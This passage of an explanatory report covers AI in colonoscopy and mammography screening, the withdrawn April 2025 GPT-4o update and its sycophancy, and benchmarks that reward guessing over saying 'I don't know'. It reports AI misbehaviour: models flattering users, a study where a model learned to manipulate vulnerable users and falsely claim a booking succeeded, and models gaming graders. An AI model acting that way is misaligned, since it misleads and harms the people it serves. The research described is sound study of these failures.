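Even if AI did cause the fall, "loss of skill" may be the wrong name for it, because three months is a short time to forget decades of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused, which would be a form of effort crowding-out that spread to cases without AI. In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". They think doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to other tasks, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel, and that this is dangerous only if hospitals don't preserve the ability to work without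 AI. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. In their published reply, Budzyń and colleagues said their study was designed to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

One of its members, Yuichi Mori, also took part in a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

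| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of up to about 5 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest loss. AI hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

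The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the third phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Even a temporary loss would be a problem for a hospital that uses AI every day and needs its doctors to cope when the system fails.

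Longer exposure may matter more. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at one Japanese centre found that doctors' performance without AI did not decline, and that those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, considers this reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who had relied on an automated system for over a decade. When they lost it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

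### A detection rate that can mislead

The Japanese data led to a different worry, about the detection rate itself. When doctors worked alone, the rate was a good guide to their thoroughness, because a doctor who found many small growths had probably looked everywhere. An AI can raise the rate by pointing out tiny growths already in view, without making the examination more thorough. In the 28 randomised trials, the increase in detection came mainly from very small growths, and doctors using AI also removed more growths of a usually harmless kind.

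Henry and East (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors in Okumura's study found invasive cancer in 0.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 1.8% without it. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths while more dangerous ones go unnoticed. If so, measured performance would improve while screening got worse.

Okumura's group answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the difference came from only 16 cancers with AI and 31 without, in a study that didn't randomise patients. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and the group thinks differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. That seems right, since a doctor is unlikely to overlook a 2 cm tumour because the software highlighted a 3 mm growth elsewhere. But both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether finding more adenomas with AI prevents more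 cancers.

### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial comes closer to answering that sort of question for breast cancer. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's national screening programme to one of two ways of reading a mammogram. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual. In the other group, an AI first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

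Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines them with earlier results on detection and workload from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
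| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading work | Usual level | 44% lower |

*Interval cancers* are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Some develop after the screening and others were already present, so a rise would suggest that radiologists were missing more. There were 82 with AI and 93 without. The trial was designed to check that AI didn't increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase. The trial therefore met its goal but did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The most worrying kinds were less common with AI, including aggressive subtypes (43 against 59), but these comparisons were only descriptive.

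The increase in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble also raises it. Screening with AI found about 75 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may still have saved lives, but the trial did not measure deaths. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

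### Why MASAI turned out differently

CAD gave radiologists more to look at on every scan, whereas the AI in MASAI was mainly used to select scans for a second radiologist. The 44% reduction in readings implies an average of about 1.1 per scan instead of 2. Every scan still had at least one reader, but only about one in eight had two, and the scans most likely to contain cancer got the most attention. Part of the benefit therefore came from changing how the programme used its staff, which a test of the AI alone would not measure.

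Under this arrangement, a radiologist may pay less attention to a scan that the AI has scored as low-risk. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting scans can also shift radiologists' judgement, because the high-risk pile contains more cancers than they are used to. MASAI didn't isolate these effects, but it measured the outcome of the whole process, and cancers that radiologists missed because of them could show up later as interval cancers (see "How to measure the risk of the deployed system"). The trial also assigned women to groups at random, so a change in the patients could not explain its result, though it might explain the one in Poland.

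Randomising patients doesn't solve every problem the Polish study raised. If the same radiologists read scans with and without AI, any general decline in their skill would affect both groups, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it. MASAI also used newer software than Fenton studied, and took place in a country where radiologists recall far fewer healthy women than the Americans did. Because it didn't test the same AI purely as an assistant, it can't show how much of the difference was due to sorting the scans.

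Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, said in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that many Swedish regions had started using AI and that getting started was "in principle" just a matter of adding software to existing systems. But a hospital that installs the software without MASAI's rule for assigning readers is using a different system from the one in the trial, which matters if it wants the same results.

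Local conditions can also change how an AI performs. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system caught 54% of cancers, including some that appeared only later, compared with 44% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care. The new data differed enough from the old scans that they had to reset the system's thresholds.

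Even an upgrade to MASAI's own AI would not make it better at flagging cancers that radiologists miss, which is one of its main weaknesses. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7, which the trial used, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The new version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which had got past the radiologists, the share was 44.5% with the new version and 45.0% with the old.

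## The GPT-4o update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

A company that runs a chatbot can easily learn whether a user liked an answer, but it rarely learns whether the chatbot's advice about a marriage or a business plan was any good. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to a version that users had preferred in a trial. It withdrew the update within days because the new version showed too much *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests.

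### What changed in training

The fullest account of the update is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). OpenAI trains its chat models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes answers, the company scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each score is a *reward signal*, a number that represents some quality of the answer, such as whether it is correct, safe or popular with users. The model's behaviour depends on which signals the company combines and how it weights them.

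The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of users' feedback, fresher data and improvements to ChatGPT's memory, which carries information over from earlier conversations. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

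Changes that are harmless on their own can cause harm when combined. Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.15 points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.05, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. Training then pushes the model towards flattery even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

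OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so it isn't clear how much that signal contributed. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's shorter first account, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs data as a normal part of training. The new element may therefore have been the separate signal, or its weight, rather than the use of thumbs data.

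### The tests and the testers

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran it through fixed sets of questions, safety tests and hands-on sessions with experienced staff. It then ran an *A/B test*, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, so that the company can compare how the two groups respond. Results on the fixed tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

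Some staff who tried the model said it felt "slightly off". OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers rather than these impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison considered this the company's biggest mistake (Willison, 2025, in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B testing, users preferred the answers of one of these, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH too readily prolonged conversations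 and praised the user.

The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the newspaper that the tone team had set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem but never recorded it as a test result. If the newspaper's version is right, OpenAI had noticed the problem before release and lacked only a measurement of it to weigh against the A/B results.

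The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Many users immediately complained that ChatGPT gave unearned praise. When one person mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, it replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

Users preferred HH in the trial and then complained about it. Perhaps people enjoy a flattering answer when they rate it on its own, but find constant flattery irritating after a few days, or embarrassing once they see everyone else getting the same compliments. The people who complained may also have been a vocal minority. OpenAI has not said whether HH's ratings fell after the release.

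The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Nobody has measured how much harm HH did in the few days it was available. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died, and some families sued (see "Chatbots that refuse less"). But these cases involved several versions of the model, and worrying messages from users had reached OpenAI's leaders in March, before HH came out. HH had higher approval than its predecessor but was also more sycophantic, probably because training had rewarded approval. It plausibly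 did more harm too, but this is unproven.

### How approval can rise along with harm

In another example with made-up figures, a chatbot has a million users, of whom 1,000 are vulnerable, for instance because they are prone to delusions. Its new version is more agreeable than the old one.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Approval among 999,000 other users | 80% | 84% |
| Approval among 1,000 vulnerable users | 80% | 95% |
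| Overall approval | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Vulnerable users who come to serious harm | 20 | 100 |

Serious harm is five times as common, yet approval has risen by four percentage points. There are so few vulnerable users that their ratings barely affect the average. If all 1,000 had disliked the new version, overall approval would still have been 83.9%.

An A/B test wouldn't reveal the problem either. With 10,000 users on each version, the rise in approval would be far too large to be due to chance. But each group would include only about 10 vulnerable people, and if the new version seriously harmed one user in 10,000, more than a third of such tests would include nobody it harmed. The harm might also take months to develop, and the test would have ended long before then. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update, so harm at that rate would affect 50,000 people.

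The assumption that vulnerable users give higher ratings has some support. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for those that might leave people with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

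Most conversations that risked creating false beliefs got worse as they went on, so testing single answers would miss much of the problem. In around 50 cases, people seemed to have acted on such beliefs, for example by ending a relationship, and most of them expressed no regret. Someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to press thumbs-down. By contrast, people who had sent a partner or relative an AI-written message often regretted it immediately. Asking users for a rating a day later might therefore detect some kinds of harm but not others.

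The classifier could only estimate risk from the text, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that flattery itself raises ratings. In its experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. People who got the sycophantic one rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25% more in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

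These results measure what people intended to do after a single conversation, not what they did. Nobody heard the other side of each conflict, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. In the published version, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in total and find that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the preprint, the human answers came from popular Reddit posts and advice columnists, who may be blunter than a friend.

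The person asking for personal advice is usually the main safeguard against bad advice. If sycophancy makes people trust a chatbot more, they may be less likely to catch its errors.

### Return visits

By April 2025, the share of people who came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI's own account of the update is less specific, listing "usage patterns" among the things it compares in A/B tests. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. OpenAI had given the same reason in August in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), adding that it cared less about clicks or time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do.

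OpenAI's reply is reasonable but incomplete. People return to a tool that works, and a return visit is harder to fake than a polite thumbs-up, but Cheng's participants also wanted to return to the chatbot that flattered them. Flattery can therefore raise both return visits and ratings, and a developer who checks one against the other may gain false confidence.

Heavy use can also be a sign of poor well-being. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, although this may be because unhappy people use it more.

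In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His warning linked to a memo with several goals, including 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The greater risk of such a goal is that a company changes the model's behaviour to reach it. If nothing else changed, 5% more use would mean only about 5% more harm, but even a small rise in sycophancy could matter more than that.

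### Experiments on models that learn to please

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reported harmful effects of training on user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to earn approval from simulated users played by other AI models. Some of these users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to give it. In another task, the user couldn't see that a booking tool had failed, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

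In the therapy-style conversations, the researchers then made only some of the users respond well to harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users did, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training. A developer's sycophancy test can therefore miss the problem if it doesn't include the kind of user the model has learned to treat differently.

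Two remedies did not solve the problem. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the model's test results but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another AI to screen out bad conversations stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

All the users in the study were simulated, and the researchers had designed them to reward harmful answers. The study shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't show that this happened at OpenAI. The targeting also depended on background information about each user, which a chatbot with memory is more likely to have. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

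Models can also become more sycophantic without any reward for approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on 3,667 chatbot replies. An AI had rewritten these replies in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep the content the same. The researchers then asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

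| Questions | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Average over the four sets, question alone | 7.4 |
| User also expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User also states a false belief | 11.0 |

The original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the set, so an extra 7.4 points is a large increase. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average rise was below 9 points on each of the four sets.

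Tests that developers commonly use would have missed most of this. The warm models refused dangerous requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on broad knowledge and school mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. To check whether any retraining would have caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold tone. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the warm style, or something that came with it, was very probably responsible.

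This is relevant to the GPT-4o update because OpenAI's first account described an attempt to improve the model's "default personality". Warmth may have added to the effect of the thumbs signal, but Ibrahim and colleagues used a much simpler training method than OpenAI's and didn't test the withdrawn version. In their study, instructing models to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training them to be. A company could reward accuracy while it trains for warmth, or train on examples of people disagreeing kindly.

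### Later models and releases

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates.

OpenAI trained GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, with a separate reward signal that penalized sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

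These figures compare GPT-5 with a later GPT-4o, not with HH, for which OpenAI published no score. They may also overstate GPT-5's improvement, since a model trained against a sycophancy score could learn to avoid whatever the grader looks for without becoming much more honest. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an outside comparison, by Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists, which also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts on a further update in October, which produced 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

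Some users found GPT-5 cold and wanted GPT-4o back. According to Fortune (2026), 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, and some of them protested. Their loyalty isn't evidence that GPT-4o was good or bad for them, which is the basic difficulty with using approval as a measure.

OpenAI's release tests have since become more like real use. To test the August 2026 update described in *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI had an AI play a difficult user in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, then counted how many of the model's replies met OpenAI's policies. Such a test can detect problems that build up over many messages. The following month, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described a separate check that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before staff could use it. That check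 covers whether a model acts against instructions or safety rules, not whether it flatters people.

In the long self-harm conversations, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway, reporting that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses and that it would investigate why the two results differed. As with HH, OpenAI went ahead despite a warning sign after trials with users looked better. This time it used the trials to look for bad responses rather than to measure whether people liked them. That is a much better test, although it needs a great many users to be informative about conversations this rare.

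## Models that answer more questions and say "I don't know" less

User approval isn't the only score that can reward the wrong behaviour. Most tests of a model's knowledge report the share of questions it answers correctly, so a confident wrong answer counts the same as "I don't know". To the person asking, they are very different. An *abstention*, in which the model says that it doesn't know, leaves the person to look elsewhere, whereas a wrong answer can do damage unless somebody catches it. If a developer raises a model's accuracy by training it to guess, its users get a few more right answers and perhaps many more wrong ones. (Declining for safety reasons is a separate matter; see "Chatbots that refuse less".)

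### Why guessing wins

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If it asks a model for a stranger's birthday, a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing scores 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that under this scoring rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining, whatever the question.

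"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points, while a reply with factual errors might get 5 or 6.

The paper also explains why models give false answers, or *hallucinations*. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. It can learn spelling from patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only learn the ones it reads. Under simplified assumptions, the paper proves that a pretrained model's rate of false answers about such facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the text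 contains no mistakes. Later training can teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but that lowers its score on most benchmarks.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other rows.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
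|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Right when it answered | 24% | 46% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two points higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini's, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each right answer adds one point and each wrong answer subtracts *L* points, then per 100 questions o4-mini scores 24 − 75*L* and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26*L*. The scores are equal when *L* is 2/49, or about 0.04. GPT-5-thinking-mini is therefore the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does at least a twentieth as much harm as a right answer does good.

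The older model is the one that guesses, so the upgrade didn't make things worse, but a developer who went by accuracy alone could have rejected the newer, safer model. OpenAI released it anyway, which suggests that accuracy scores affect release decisions less than the argument implies.

The newer model was also slightly more accurate than the older one when both were told to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version of the paper in *Nature*, and then told both models to make their best guess. The newer model's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so most of its abstentions had prevented errors.

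### A stated penalty for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take points off for wrong answers. If a model has a probability *p* of being right and a wrong answer costs *L* points, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Abstaining earns zero, so answering is better only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

To make a model answer only when its confidence is above *t*, the penalty must therefore be

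*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs a penalty of 3, and 90% needs a penalty of 9. Ordinary accuracy tests have no penalty, which corresponds to a threshold of zero.

Some school exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add two suggestions. First, each question should state the penalty. A made-up acronym matters less than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and because the harm from an error varies this way, developers are unlikely to agree on one threshold for everything. Stating the penalty means they don't have to, because a single model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers. Second, the penalties should be part of the main benchmarks that developers already compete on. A separate test for hallucinations has little influence if dozens of better-known tests reward guessing.

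To see what accuracy tests discourage, they tried a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the changes per 100 questions, calculated from the paper's scores. The last column gives the penalty above which the safeguard is worth having.

| | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Break-even penalty |
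|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 19 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 30 | 0.23 |
| Grok 4 | 13 | 32 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, it improved every model's score.

When the questions stated how the answers would be scored, the safeguard helped all four models at every penalty above zero. The models also improved at a penalty of zero, but there the researchers had replaced the safeguard with a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better never to answer, even though the questions stated the penalty for a wrong answer.

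Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely mention a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model could learn to abstain when a question states a penalty for wrong answers and keep guessing when it doesn't. The experiment also didn't train models under different scoring rules, so it can't show how many of today's false answers are due to benchmark scoring.

### How models became less evasive

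In an earlier study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that training had turned evasive models into confident ones. They tested 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM. The tasks were adding numbers, solving anagrams, answering questions about geography and science, and reformatting information. The researchers classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant.

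Larger models and models trained further to follow instructions gave more correct answers. But in some models, the further training also nearly eliminated responses that avoided the question, and many incorrect answers took their place. The LLaMA and BLOOM families include pairs of models with the same pretraining, only one of which had the further training, so the further training very probably caused this change. Models also didn't become much more likely to avoid a question as it got harder, which is when saying "I don't know" would be most useful.

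In a second part of the study, people judged whether the models' outputs were correct. They often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as difficult. The only exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check, and where people rarely accepted wrong answers. So the models gave more wrong answers than before, and many of the new ones would have misled users, which an avoidant response can't do.

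When the later models did avoid a question, they were more likely than the earliest ones to say that they didn't know. The earliest models often produced text that wasn't an answer at all. Most of the study's participants were not experts. The newest models in the study date from 2023, and none of the models used tools or the more elaborate reasoning methods of models released since.

Zhou and colleagues also describe how improvement can increase use. Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add numbers with 50 digits or more, which invites people to rely on them for arithmetic, and then they sometimes failed at an easy sum. (An update can also move errors to questions that users have learned to trust; see "A more accurate update whose errors fall in new places".)

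### Leading models in 2026

A benchmark called AA-Omniscience now scores abstention in roughly the way Kalai and colleagues recommend. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without searching the web. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident and say that abstaining is better than being wrong, but give no exact penalty. The score is

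100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

This amounts to a penalty of 1, which means a confidence threshold of 50%. The benchmark also reports a *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting tied for the best accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrong and scored about −10. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right but scored higher, about −6, because its hallucination rate was 26%.

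Scores have since risen a great deal. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's model had taken the lead with 13 points, mainly because it answered more questions correctly, while hallucination rates remained high. The next table combines the original results with later listings by Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark. Subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

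| | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, early 2026 | 56% | 40% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, early 2026 | 55% | 22% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 67 |

From Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro, accuracy fell by a point while wrong answers dropped by nearly half, an improvement that an accuracy score alone would not show.

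The Claude Fable result comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on this version, so the real progress is probably greater than the table shows. But Fable leads because it answers so many questions correctly, and it still guesses a lot. It failed to give a fully right answer to 21% of the questions, and more than half of those responses were wrong answers. This share, called the hallucination rate, is only 4% for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, so a low rate on its own doesn't make a model useful.

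Which of these models is safest depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of *L*, Fable would score 79 − 12*L*, which falls below zero when *L* reaches about 6.6, equivalent to a confidence threshold of 87%. For work that requires 90% confidence, giving no answers would be better than giving the ones Fable gave here, although it might abstain more under stricter instructions. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% would score above zero at the 90% threshold if it got more than about 27% of the questions right.

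### Fewer medical disclaimers

A model can also answer a question and warn the user not to rely on the answer. The warning doesn't reduce the model's errors, but it may raise the catch rate by prompting people to check. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often chatbots gave such warnings about health. They tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 questions that patients commonly search for, asking each question three times. They also gave 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin to the models that could read images.

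GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model tested from 2022, included disclaimers in 26.3% of its answers to the written questions. The rate fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025. For images, the researchers report a fall from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is doubtful, because one of that year's four models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, still gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type. A plain average of the four models would be about 10%, which is still a large fall from 19.6%.

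Models that diagnosed the images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). The relationship was clear for mammograms but not statistically significant for X-rays or skin photographs when each type was analyzed separately, and the researchers didn't report a correlation for the written questions. Newer models tended to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers, which could produce this correlation even if neither change caused the other. The researchers couldn't see how the companies had trained their models, so they don't know why the disclaimers disappeared.

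The study counted only explicit statements that the model wasn't a medical professional or couldn't give medical advice. "I suggest you consult your physician" didn't count, although it may be the more useful warning. The old disclaimers were also badly targeted. GPT-3.5 Turbo put one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. The loss of disclaimers is well documented, but the study didn't test whether they change what patients do, so it's unknown how much they had protected anyone. People who see the same sentence under every answer may stop reading it.

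### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that people would find hard and that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get wrong.

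In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for those who could ask the AI. In the unpaid groups of the last three experiments combined, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* presents these figures as one result, but they come from different groups of people.

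In the third of the five experiments, people also rated their confidence, which averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. The fourth experiment shows most fully how people's answers changed. Some of its 843 participants gained $0.10 for each right answer and lost $0.10 for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. The table's figures for wrong answers are what remains after subtracting the other two rows from the total.

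| | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
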